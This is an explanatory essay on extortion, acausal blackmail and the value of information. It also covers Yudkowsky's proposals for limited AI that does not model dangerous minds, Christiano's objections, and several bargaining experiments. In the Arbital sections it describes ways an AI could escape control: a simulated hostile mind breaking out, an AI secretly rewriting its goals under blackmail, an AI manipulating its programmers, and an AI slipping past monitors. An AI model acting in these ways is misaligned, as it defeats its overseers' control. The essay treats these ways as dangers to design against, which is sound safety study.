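# Updateless choice and precommitment as alternatives to not thinking about dangerous agents

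## How thinking about another agent can harm the thinker

A threat is a plan to harm someone unless they comply, and an extorter is an agent that makes threats to gain compliance. An agent makes a threat only because it may change what the victim does. Unlike the harm from a flood or disease, a threat's success therefore depends on whether the victim can understand it and how they would respond.

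Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have considered two kinds of defence. The first is to avoid the harmful thought. People practise deliberate ignorance, choosing not to acquire or work out available information. Some AI researchers have proposed limits on which other minds an AI may model, meaning reason about in enough detail to predict their choices. The second defence allows the thought, but the victim chooses a response by a rule that gives the extorter nothing to gain from the victim's knowledge.

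The line between threats and hard bargaining is not always clear. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a paper on why an advanced AI might rewrite its own goals, compares a bargainer who will accept nothing under $80 of a $100 pot with one who reasonably asks for $50, and with a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. The barista makes no threat under the definition above, because a café would keep its coffee from people who don't pay even if this never changed anyone's mind. The $80 bargainer is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether he would hold out against someone he knew would never give in.

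### A game of extortion

A small game shows the mechanism. The extorter first predicts how the victim would respond to a threat, and only then decides whether to make one. The payoffs are these:

| Outcome | Victim | Extorter |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the victim pays | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, and the victim does not pay | −100 | −1 |

If the extorter believes the target will pay with probability p, its expected gain from a threat is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. An extorter that loses little when a threat fails can therefore expect to gain from making threats even if most of them fail.

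The last row assumes that the extorter carries out the threat after a refusal, even though doing so loses it 1. Real extorters may bluff. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, rule out bluffing by having a program carry out the threat. In their "Mechanical Blackmail", a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. Because she would lose far more from publication than she would gain from payment, she needs to be about 99.9 percent sure of payment before she starts the program, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she is a perfect predictor.

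The first of three victims in the simpler game is unaware of the extorter. It has never reasoned about the extorter and would not recognise a threat from it, so a threat would not change what it does. The extorter foresees that it would lose 1 and gain nothing by making a threat, so it makes none. Both end with a payoff of 0.

A compliant victim understands the threat and pays, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. This reasoning is sound once the threat has been made. But the extorter can go through the same reasoning beforehand, and it makes the threat because it expects the victim to pay.

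The refuser understands the threat just as well and has a reputation for never paying. A well-informed extorter expects to lose 1 by threatening her, so it makes no threat, and she ends with 0, the same as the unaware victim. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* reaches the same conclusion about an AI. Blackmailers would probably leave it alone if they believed that it would never pay, even when it found their threat credible. This result depends heavily on the extorter being well-informed, since an extorter that ignores its predictions will threaten the refuser anyway, and she then loses 100.

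Even a careful extorter will sometimes misjudge. Suppose it threatens someone who will not pay with probability e. The unaware victim and the refuser then lose 100e on average, against the compliant victim's 10, and they come out ahead as long as e stays under 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same sum with their own figures. At an error rate of 0.09 percent a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer $1,000, so the agent they recommend refuses, even with the letter in hand and even knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Above 0.1 percent the sum favours paying. (They give 0.011 percent as a rate at which to pay, which by their own arithmetic must be a slip for 0.11.)

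People often predict how others will respond before acting, as the extorter does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that opponents in games commonly model each other, and that modelling how another individual decides is much like judging them by reputation. A racketeer who asks around about which shopkeepers pay is making the same kind of prediction, though less accurately.

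A threat is worth making only if the victim understands it and then gives in. The unaware victim doesn't understand the threat, and the refuser understands it but won't give in, so both get the same payoff.

### Threats that arrive and threats that no one sends

An ordinary blackmailer sends a message, such as a letter, and a victim who has never thought about blackmailers understands the threat on reading it. Ignorance protects the victim only if the blackmailer knows that the victim will not receive or open letters. Most people cannot arrange that, and once they have read the letter, they can only choose how to respond.

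In acausal extortion, the victim works out what a distant or merely possible agent would threaten, without receiving any message from it. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question on the rationality forum LessWrong, compares this to acausal trade, in which two agents simulate each other to predict each other's actions. In acausal extortion, one of them uses the arrangement to apply a negative incentive.

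If the game's extorter is somewhere that no signal can reach the victim from, such as the far future, its threat can gain something only if the victim thinks of such an agent, works out what it would want and what it would do to those who refuse, and concludes that it would predict this reasoning and act on the result. The victim's own thinking then conveys the threat, as the letter did before. If the victim never thinks of such an agent, the extorter spends 1 and gains nothing, as it did with the unaware victim. A reply in the LessWrong thread *are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal ...* concludes that such extortion works only to the extent that people spend time thinking about who might want to extort them and commit resources to helping.

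All of this is speculative. The best-known version, "Roko's basilisk", comes from a 2010 forum post about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, the idea does not work and nobody had ever fallen victim to it. Raemon reproduces his reasons in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for anxious readers. The simplest is that the extorter gains nothing by following through, because the victim has already acted by the time it could carry out the harm. In the game, following through would only lower the extorter's payoff by 1.

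Yudkowsky grants that this reason is not conclusive. Under several alternatives to standard decision theory, two agents can cooperate without any contact because each can predict the other, and a similar argument might give an extorter a reason to follow through. But an extorter would most like to be believed without having to carry out its threat, so the victim has no reason to give in unless the victim can tell whether the extorter would follow through. Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get into that position even on purpose.

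One commenter under Raemon's post asks whether the AI might follow through on its threat simply because doing so slightly raises the odds of compliance. This seems to assume the point in dispute, since the odds rise only if the victim can reason well enough to track what the AI will really do. Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length, offers a better challenge. He argues that agents would not need to simulate each other in full, because each could write a short proof about what the other would do. Such proofs would require less computation, but they would still have to start from facts about the other agent, which a person vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't have.

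There is more reason to worry when both parties are machines. Yudkowsky allows that two AIs that know enough about each other might overcome the obstacle, at least if both want to cooperate. Another commenter accepts that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably fails, but worries about the period after people build advanced AI, when the argument from human limitations no longer applies. No one has shown that such extortion would succeed then, and the worry depends on unsettled questions in decision theory.

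### Why free information can do harm

The idea that someone might do better by knowing less conflicts with a well-known theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

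Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof and its conditions. "Free" rules out every cost, including time and lost opportunities. The decision-maker must choose the act with the highest expected utility, and must revise beliefs in the standard way on learning something. Suppose the evidence is the answer to a question. Write Cr(p) for the probability that the decision-maker now gives to the answer p, EU(a) for the expected utility of an act a, and EU(a | p) for its expected utility after learning p. Then

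Σₚ Cr(p) · maxₐ EU(a | p) ≥ maxₐ EU(a).

On the left, the decision-maker learns the answer and then picks the best act for it. On the right, she picks one act without learning the answer. She could still pick that act after learning any answer, so learning first cannot do worse on average. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to evidence that leaves some doubt about what one has learned.

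For example, a householder can close her shutters at a cost of 10, and loses 100 if a storm hits while they are open. Storms come on one day in five. Always leaving the shutters open costs her 20 a day on average, and always closing them costs 10. With a free and perfect forecast, she closes them only when a storm is coming, and her average cost falls to 2 a day.

The extorter case has the same stakes as the storm: 10 to avert the harm and 100 to suffer it. If threats came on one day in five whatever the victim knew, understanding them would be just as valuable as the forecast. But the extorter never threatens a victim who cannot understand a threat, and always threatens one who understands and will take the better option. The informed victim therefore loses 10, while the ignorant one loses nothing. This is consistent with Good's proof, which requires, as Ahmed and Salow stress, that making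 the observation not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. This game fails that condition because the victim's ability to understand a threat determines whether there will be one.

Economists have long known of cases like this. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use the example of two firms that make the same product. If the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, each firm earns 16 when they choose their output simultaneously. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's choice before making its own, the leader produces more, because it knows that the follower's best reply is to cut back. The leader then earns 18 and the follower 9. The follower would gladly ignore what it sees, but it cannot do so credibly, because once the leader has moved, cutting back is its best option. The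 compliant victim is in the same position. Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that extra information can hurt a player in almost any game, unless the allowed changes to the game are restricted in advance.

Sometimes the harm does not depend on what the agent learns. In a case from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a person will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the person to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected the person not to. The other box is empty. The chooser initially thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, for an expected $1. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor expected this and takes the black box, which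 is worth 50 cents by her initial probabilities, so by those probabilities she does better not to look. Schwarz assumes that she rates acts only by what they cause.

An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises when people know or spread true information. Understanding the threat is such a hazard for a victim who would comply, but it is harmless to one who would refuse, as long as the extorter correctly predicts her refusal.

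### Policies, priors and commitments

A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does for each thing it might observe. Two examples are "pay if a threat arrives, otherwise carry on" and "carry on whatever arrives". An extorter that predicts the victim's responses in effect learns the part of the victim's policy that deals with threats, including responses the victim may never have to make.

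A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it learns a given piece of information. The victim's prior covers both the case where the extorter makes a threat and the case where it doesn't, and it can include the belief that the extorter's choice depends on the victim's policy.

Updating means revising those probabilities in response to evidence. In the standard method, the new probability of a claim is the prior probability that the claim and the evidence are both true, divided by the prior probability of the evidence. When the threat arrives, a victim who updates rules out every case in which there was no threat, and must then choose between losing 10 by paying and losing 100 by refusing. Judged by the prior, refusing is the better policy, because against an accurate extorter a victim with that policy loses nothing, while one with a policy of paying loses 10. Updateless choice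 means acting on the policy that is best by the prior, even after observing which situation one is in.

Precommitment is binding oneself to a course of action before being tempted to abandon it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents who follow either of the two standard decision theories would pay up in Mechanical Blackmail, but would also spend money beforehand on a binding promise to refuse. In the game above, such a promise is worth up to 10 to the compliant victim. The victim must make it before the extorter makes its prediction, and the extorter must be able to find out about it.

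## Building an AI that does not model dangerous minds

In the extortion game, the unaware victim did as well as the refuser without needing a rule for dealing with threats. An AI's designers could try to produce this ignorance by building a system that never reasons about the agents that might threaten it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for this between 2015 and 2017 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

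He was mainly worried about distant superintelligences. These are far more capable agents that are out of causal reach, so a local AI can only reason about them. One might, for example, belong to an alien civilisation too far away to send any signal.

### Four dangers and no known use

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists four ways in which thinking about such an agent could go wrong:

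- The AI might model a hostile superintelligence in so much detail that it is in effect running one, which could then break out.
- It might come to believe that it is probably inside a simulation, where the true causes of what it observes are whatever the superintelligence wants them to be.
- It might give in to blackmail, for instance by secretly rewriting its own goals to favour paperclips because it predicts that a paperclip-making superintelligence would otherwise do something terrible.
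- It might commit mindcrime, meaning harm to a conscious being that exists only inside a detailed simulation, while modelling an alien civilisation.

Of the four dangers, only blackmail is a threat as defined earlier, so a rule for refusing threats would not address the other three. An AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would avoid all four. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains why in the simulation case. The immediate harm comes from the local AI's own model of the superintelligence, because the superintelligence has no other way to affect the AI.

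His main argument is that the ability to model such agents brings risk without benefit. No known task for a limited AI requires it to think about distant superintelligences. An AI asked to find a cancer treatment needs to know a lot about cells and drugs, but nothing about what aliens want. In terms of Good's theorem on free evidence, information has no value when the same act is best whatever the answer is. If that is true of every task the AI will receive, even a small chance of harm is a reason not to think about these agents.

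The argument covers only known tasks. Someone may yet think of a task that requires such reasoning, and a capable AI could arrive at the subject without being asked. Arbital gives the example of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. An AI trying to explain this would naturally consider what advanced civilisations do. Its designers would therefore have to block a reasonable question and remove any incentive the AI had to ask it.

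Yudkowsky makes this case only for limited systems. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms "genie", for an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort, and "Sovereign", for one that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Designers can limit a genie's abilities to what its tasks require, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Yudkowsky recommends keeping any AI short of a full Sovereign ignorant of distant superintelligences, unless its designers are extremely confident that it is robust and shares their values.

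The restriction makes sense because a Sovereign planning for the far future might have good reasons to ask what other agents exist. The argument from useless knowledge would then not apply, and the Sovereign would need a way to think about extorters safely. Yudkowsky hopes only that building a genie instead of a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

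### Behaviorist AI and its two designs

Yudkowsky also considered a much wider restriction. His "behaviorist genie" is an AI whose designers keep it from modelling any mind in more detail than a short list of permitted models allows. According to Arbital, the name refers to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads.

Keeping an AI from modeling minds in general might ease more problems than only keeping it from modeling distant superintelligences. An AI with a poor understanding of minds would find it harder to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also be less likely to create conscious simulations of people and would have more trouble redesigning itself. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, it could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology, and so capable of some achievements large enough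 to change humanity's prospects, the usual example being nanotechnology.

But the argument from useless knowledge is much weaker here, because knowledge of human minds is useful for many tasks. Arbital concedes that the restriction is very severe. The AI could give little help with cognitive science or the design of safer AI, and it would struggle to work out what people want even when they give it a single order. It would still need most of what researchers call corrigibility, which means letting people correct it or shut it down without resisting.

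Yudkowsky describes two families of design. In one, the AI monitors its own reasoning and may be able to rewrite itself. When it detects that a problem is about to become one about minds, it handles the problem with a special class of permitted models. For example, an AI planning a road junction would have to switch to a permitted model when the flow of cars depended on what drivers decide. It might use a table of average reaction times, and it would not model the drivers in any more detail.

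Building an AI that does not model dangerous minds would take several tools that nobody has. The designers would need a test that can certify that a computation is not a person. It would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and have no loopholes, yet still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. They would need a similar test for the AI's changes to its own program. They would also need a set of human models that are clearly not conscious, and a reliable way to detect whenever the AI starts to model a human, including when it models something that humans merely affect. The AI might be allowed a better model of what its programmers intend, though not one good enough to manipulate them.

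Blocking thoughts about distant civilisations may be the easiest part. Arbital suggests that leaving aliens out should not affect the rest of the AI's model of the world, since none are visible.

The other kind of design is a fixed system with little ability to model minds. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that runs on algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its power might come from running on a very large computing cluster, while its builders continuously monitor what it is working on. Because such an AI has no general skill at modeling minds, its builders only have to stop it from acquiring that skill or building it somewhere else, rather than detect and redirect a skill it already has.

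Keeping an AI from changing how it thinks could still be hard. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators because mental arithmetic was inconvenient. An AI that would prefer to think differently might also build a tool, and that tool might model minds. Constant supervision would catch most such attempts but could miss some. A fixed system also gives up whatever it could have gained by improving itself, so a less cautious project might overtake it. Arbital gives this as one reason MIRI did not confine itself to such designs.

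### Can an AI stay ignorant of one thing?

Both designs are difficult because facts are connected. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky asks how to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement, and that does not want to know what is there. The AI would see what you carried in and out and how much electricity the house used. To predict those things well, it might build something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

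Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a fine mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that it is divisible by 9, so the mathematician would have to ignore that rule whenever this number came up. Someone might also ask for 3 times 111, and the answer would show that 333 is not prime. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had investigated how to create such a gap in an AI's knowledge in a way that would last once the AI could reflect on its own design.

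He also points out that designers who want to keep an AI from modelling aliens only need to make it ignorant enough about aliens to prevent the harm, and they can give up some accuracy elsewhere to do so. This is less demanding than making the AI totally ignorant of aliens while keeping its knowledge of everything else perfect.

This helps the narrow proposal more than the wide one. Few of the facts an engineering AI needs are connected to alien civilisations. Human minds are harder to avoid modelling, because they produced most of what the AI observes.

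### Permitted topics and separate domains

Designers can limit what the AI thinks about either by listing forbidden topics and allowing everything else, or by listing permitted topics and forbidding everything else. Yudkowsky favours the second method, known as whitelisting, or "ruling things in". Its advantage is that it stops the AI from thinking about kinds of dangerous minds that the designers failed to foresee, which a list of forbidden topics would allow.

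With a fixed system, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI took it up. They would then only have to reject distant superintelligences and the manipulation of programmers as subjects. According to Arbital, this might provide most of the protection needed, as long as the AI never bypasses the list of approved subjects, even by accident. But the monitors would have to be very vigilant, and they could have far too much to check. An AI that tried to open one new area of human modelling every second would send them 86,400 requests a day.

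Yudkowsky returned to these ideas in 2022, in a work of collaborative fiction in which researchers in an imaginary civilisation have planned how they would build a limited AI if an emergency forced them to. One of their principles is that every boundary inside the system, or in its picture of the world, should be defined by listing what falls inside it. Another is that the AI should work out only what its task requires it to know.

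The fictional researchers also want the AI to keep domains of thought apart. While it designs a tool for handling molecules, it should not draw on its model of its operators. Yudkowsky writes that many threats come from reasoning across domains. This is plausible for acausal extortion, which works only if the AI connects a distant agent's wishes with its current task. An AI that considers the molecular tool in isolation never makes that connection.

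### Ignorance and blackmail resistance as layers

In the same story, a limited AI assigned to fill a cauldron begins to suspect that it is inside a box built by hostile aliens who foresaw that people would create it. The aliens will give it the worst score it can receive unless it writes its plan in a way that influences its human operators. The AI might also reason that far more copies of it exist in alien boxes than in the real world, and conclude that the real outcome hardly matters.

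Yudkowsky thinks several of the other principles should each stop this from being fatal. He does not say which, but limits on scores and probabilities are obvious candidates. The AI's scores run only from 0 to 1, so no one can threaten it with an unlimited loss. If a possibility less likely than one in a million seems important enough to affect its plan, the AI stops and reports an error.

Even so, he calls "Actually just don't model other minds at all" a better principle. The AI may follow every safety rule, but an accurate model of a mind without such rules has to break them. Such a model might escape or leak information, and it might be conscious. A ban on modelling minds avoids these problems and also excludes minds that are searching for a thought that would break the AI.

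Yudkowsky discusses blackmail under a separate principle, that the builders should never give a hastily made AI a full description of their values. He imagines that distant superintelligences find a way to blackmail the AI because its builders failed to give it a decision theory, or rule for choosing, that resists blackmail. Behaviorism ought to prevent this, he writes, but the attempt at behaviorism may have failed too. In that case it would help if the AI did not know what its builders feared most.

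He wants the AI to have both a good rule of choice and ignorance of extorters. The rule should hold if the AI does start thinking about an extorter, and the ignorance is there because the rule may contain a mistake. The mistake might be hard to find in testing, since a rule could work against every blackmailer its designers could think of and still have a flaw that a superintelligence, or the AI's model of one, would find.

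Yudkowsky set out the third safeguard in 2017, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. An AI that contains an exact formula, V, for how good any outcome is by human standards can also identify the outcome where V is lowest. If the designers are not certain that the AI is immune to extortion, they have made this outcome more likely by making it easy to identify, because it is the most effective threat anyone could make against the AI. Yudkowsky's remedy is to leave out the information needed to identify it. For instance, an early AI could learn from examples in which people give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse than death.

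The extortion game shows why this might work. If the worst outcome the victim can recognise is a loss of 5 instead of 100, even the compliant victim will refuse to pay 10, and a well-informed extorter will not threaten it. This kind of ignorance gives the AI less to lose to extorters but still lets it know they exist, so it is easier to reconcile with the rest of the AI's work than a ban on modelling minds.

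Yudkowsky considers but rejects a cleverer version, in which the designers add a second term to the AI's goals. Under this term, the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. Extorters would then threaten to write the string, which would hurt nobody. But the AI would notice that the event is likely only because its own goals single it out, so by its own standards it should build a successor without the extra term. He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, and giving it a small enough weight that the AI does not neglect everything else to prevent it. But he prefers to keep the information out altogether.

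The two layers give less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose the ban on modelling minds fails one time in 20 and the rule for refusing threats fails one time in 10. If the failures are independent, an extorter gets past both one time in 200. But the failures may well be correlated, which would raise that rate. An AI that has changed itself enough to escape a ban on certain thoughts may also have changed how it chooses, and a careless team is likely to get both layers wrong.

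### Christiano's objections

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a comment on Arbital that he found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning", and he gave three reasons.

First, the AI would have to produce a powerful mind by speculating about aliens. This could matter only if human AI research were so slow that such speculation was a far more effective way to create a powerful AI. Christiano thought that developing AI so slowly was a dead end anyway. Second, an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think. The important issue would then be whether it judges its own robustness accurately, a problem researchers have to solve in any case. Third, AI researchers will dismiss the concern as crazy. Christiano argued that if people in AI safety raise ideas like this without very solid grounds, nobody will listen when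 they raise a real concern that sounds strange.

Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of an AI that has enough computing power and potential intelligence to be extremely dangerous, but whose preferences limit it to using only a fraction of them. Inside it is a smaller, hostile mind with no such limits, which could win because it is the only one trying as hard as it can.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to Christiano's first point, where Christiano says the danger depends on which process produces the more powerful mind. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to make AI safe by limiting it, since those limits leave the AI exposed to the mind inside it. The reply is weaker against the second point, because an AI that knew its own weaknesses would avoid running something it could not contain, and Yudkowsky gives no reason to think a limited AI could not know its weaknesses.

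They largely agreed on the third point. Yudkowsky said that he would not put this danger high on a list for people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously. That affects how researchers should talk about the problem, but not whether a limited AI should be thinking about aliens.

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano raised separate doubts about behaviorist AI. He said he would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety, and that doing so would probably require a very well-coordinated world, or a well-coordinated group that had taken over. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and that flaw will probably cause trouble in some other way.

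A defender of layered safeguards could accept this last point and still keep the restriction. The builders of an early AI would not know whether something was deeply wrong with it, and they would want to limit the damage if so. The loss of effectiveness is a harder objection to answer, because the restriction protects no one if developers are unwilling to accept that loss.

How useful a behaviorist AI would be depends on how well an AI must understand the people it works for. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in the discussion under Arbital's page on task-directed AI. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user well. He thought that if it had to ask a person at every step instead, the human effort would soon become impractical. Yudkowsky thought that a cautious AI could make a burrito with few side effects, even if it had no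 idea what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. A behaviorist AI would be nearly useless if Christiano is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, it could do valuable engineering work, though perhaps not much else.

An unsigned commenter on Arbital's page about simulated environments writes that if humans can imagine these scenarios, it seems futile to try to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering them. This is a strong objection to keeping a general reasoner ignorant, but it has less force against a narrow engineering system that has never needed to consider such scenarios.

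### AI without models of people

Some supporters of the wider proposal said little about aliens. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that do not rely on modelling people.

Their leading argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the inspectors. Similarly, an exam score is weaker evidence of what a student knows if the student studied past exams instead of the subject.

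They also give a version of the argument based on blackmail. If an AI cares about human values and has an accurate description of them, others can gain by threatening those values. More generally, they expect the worst outcomes of a programming error to depend on information about humans, so an AI without that information should fail less badly.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties. Without human models, it is hard to tell an AI what to do, because people always leave things they care about out of explicit instructions. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. An AI that learns from human text and video also seems much more likely to develop models of people than one that learns in a computer-generated world. Oversight adds to the problem, because an AI can learn about the people who inspect its reasoning from the corrections they make. Kumar and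 Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all.

More recent work connected with MIRI has focused on corrigibility, which a behaviorist AI would need anyway. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making it the AI's only goal. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that earlier approaches treated corrigibility as a constraint on other goals, which gave the AI reasons to resist shutdown. He also said that essentially no experiments had followed from his proposal.

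MIRI's researchers are strongly confident that corrigibility is a hard problem, and they attribute this confidence to technical intuitions they gained from working on it. They say this in an early draft of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which is quoted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post about that material.

Harms's approach, which limits what an AI wants, is hard to combine fully with behaviorism, which limits what it can think about. An AI whose only aim is to accept correction from certain people has to recognise those people and understand what they ask for. It would need at least the richer model of its programmers that Yudkowsky was willing to allow as a special case.

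## Why people choose not to know, and norms against spreading dangerous ideas

People can often control which messages reach them, and that may be enough protection against an ordinary extorter. They can't, however, be built with a fixed list of permitted thoughts.

### Threats that never arrive

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), concluded that people can sometimes deter a threat by making themselves unreachable, even if their reason for doing so is obvious. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot contact the victim's family. Schelling also suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, that would confine all of a kidnap victim's friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping happened.

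The relatives of someone already kidnapped would presumably hate this law, because it would stop them from paying the ransom. It would instead help people who would otherwise have been kidnapped later. Similarly, the unaware victim in the extortion game benefits only because ignorance makes the threat not worth issuing.

This makes timing important. Schelling warned that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threatener has already committed himself. He also thought real ignorance might be better than pretended ignorance because it is more convincing. But if the threatener doesn't believe the ignorance is real and commits himself to the threat, both sides lose.

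Keeping the extorter ignorant can work too. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the compulsory secret ballot as a nuisance to a voter who would like to sell his vote, but a protection to one who fears coercion. A thug can tell the voter exactly what will happen if she votes the wrong way, and she can understand him perfectly well. He just has no way to find out how she voted. This works against a thug outside a polling station, but would do little against an extorter that can predict the voter's choice. (Schelling also wrote at length about precommitment.)

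### Bargainers who choose not to look

Ordinary people might not see any advantage in knowing less. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with 254 people recruited at the University of Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, each demanded between 0 and 100 points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both players got what they asked for. Otherwise, neither got anything. A made a demand first, but B could choose not to see it.

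In theory, a B who looks at A's demand is in a weak position, because A can demand 99 and leave B to choose between 1 point and nothing. If A knows that B will not look, A cannot push B into accepting 1 by demanding 99, and both would naturally ask for half. The follower firm described earlier had no credible way to ignore its rival's output. Poulsen and Roos gave B players a credible way to ignore A's demand by making the choice of whether to look irrevocable and, in one version of the game, showing that choice to A before A made a demand.

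In that version, fewer than 40 percent of B players declined to look in the first round. The players kept their roles for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time, and towards the end more than 85 percent declined. The average over all rounds was 71 percent. In another version A could not see B's choice, and there only 18 percent declined. The averages per round were as follows:

| What A could see, and what B did | A's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
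|---|---|---|---|
| A saw B's choice; B did not look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A saw B's choice; B looked | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| A did not see B's choice; B did not look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| A did not see B's choice; B looked | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

When A could see whether B chose to look, B players who didn't look earned about 50% more than those who did. When A couldn't see this, not looking substantially lowered B's earnings, because A made the same large demand either way and B often unknowingly asked for too much. This fits Schelling's view that ignorance is useful only if the other side takes it into account.

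More surprisingly, the A players lost nothing when B visibly chose ignorance. In theory, they should have dropped from about 99 points to 50. But they had never been able to get 99, because B players who saw a greedy demand often wrecked the bargain out of resentment. In a version where B always saw the demand, 70 percent of B players who faced a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20. Their resentment worked like a rough refusal policy, but both sides lost points because the A players kept testing it. By choosing ignorance, B players got a fair split without the wrecked bargains.

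A greedy demand is not quite a threat, since A wants the points for their own sake. Still, the experiment isolates the question that matters here, whether people will give up free information to change what someone else does to them. Most eventually did, but they had fifteen rounds, a very simple game and immediate feedback.

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, studied ignorance among the people making offers rather than those receiving them. They ran a one-round game in Cologne with 592 participants. A proposer offered one of two options, and if the responder rejected it, both got nothing. Option A paid the proposer €6. In one of two equally likely states, it left the responder with only €1, whereas option B split the money almost evenly. In the other state, option A was better for both of them. The responder always knew the state.

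In the unequal state, 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept option A when the proposer also knew the state, compared with 15 of 16 when the experimenters withheld that information from the proposer. The difference is only weakly significant, but in the direction Schelling expected. Responders seem to have forgiven an unfair offer from someone who could not have known it was unfair.

Other proposers could choose whether to find out. About 24 percent chose not to, and one of them explained that this provided an excuse for offering option A. In the unequal state, 7 of 12 responders would accept option A from a proposer who had chosen not to find out, and 14 of 35 would accept it from one who had found out. At those rates, offering option A would earn the ignorant proposer €3.50 on average and the informed one €2.40, but with so few responders the gap could easily be chance. Conrads and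 Irlenbusch found a somewhat clearer gap when attempts to find out failed half the time, so that responders could not tell whether a proposer's ignorance was deliberate. In that case, 21 of 31 would accept option A from an ignorant proposer and 8 of 20 from an informed one.

These results support the defence in this report's sense less than the paper's title suggests. The ignorant party here makes the demand, and gains because the other side blames them less. This is slightly worrying for a potential victim, because the person applying the pressure can use ignorance too. Ignorance also doesn't always help a bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, in which negotiators made lower offers when they knew their opponents didn't know how much money was at stake. Bargainers who don't know how much there is to divide are therefore easier to cheat, even though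 not knowing the other side's demands can protect them.

Strategy is only one reason for choosing not to know. *Homo Ignorans*, a 2016 article by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel, classifies the uses of deliberate ignorance. People use it to gain an advantage over others or to escape responsibility, as in the two experiments. They also use it to avoid distress or regret, preserve suspense, keep up their performance, judge fairly and cope with having too much to read. For example, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked not to learn whether he carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, and many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the judges can't see who is playing.

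Watson's choice would have spared him worry even if nobody else had known about it. Strategic ignorance, by contrast, works only if the other party knows about it or correctly predicts it. Someone who avoids thinking about acausal extortion could be seeking peace of mind, which requires nothing from the extorter, or trying not to be worth threatening, which relies on a distant agent correctly predicting her ignorance.

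### From private ignorance to a shared norm

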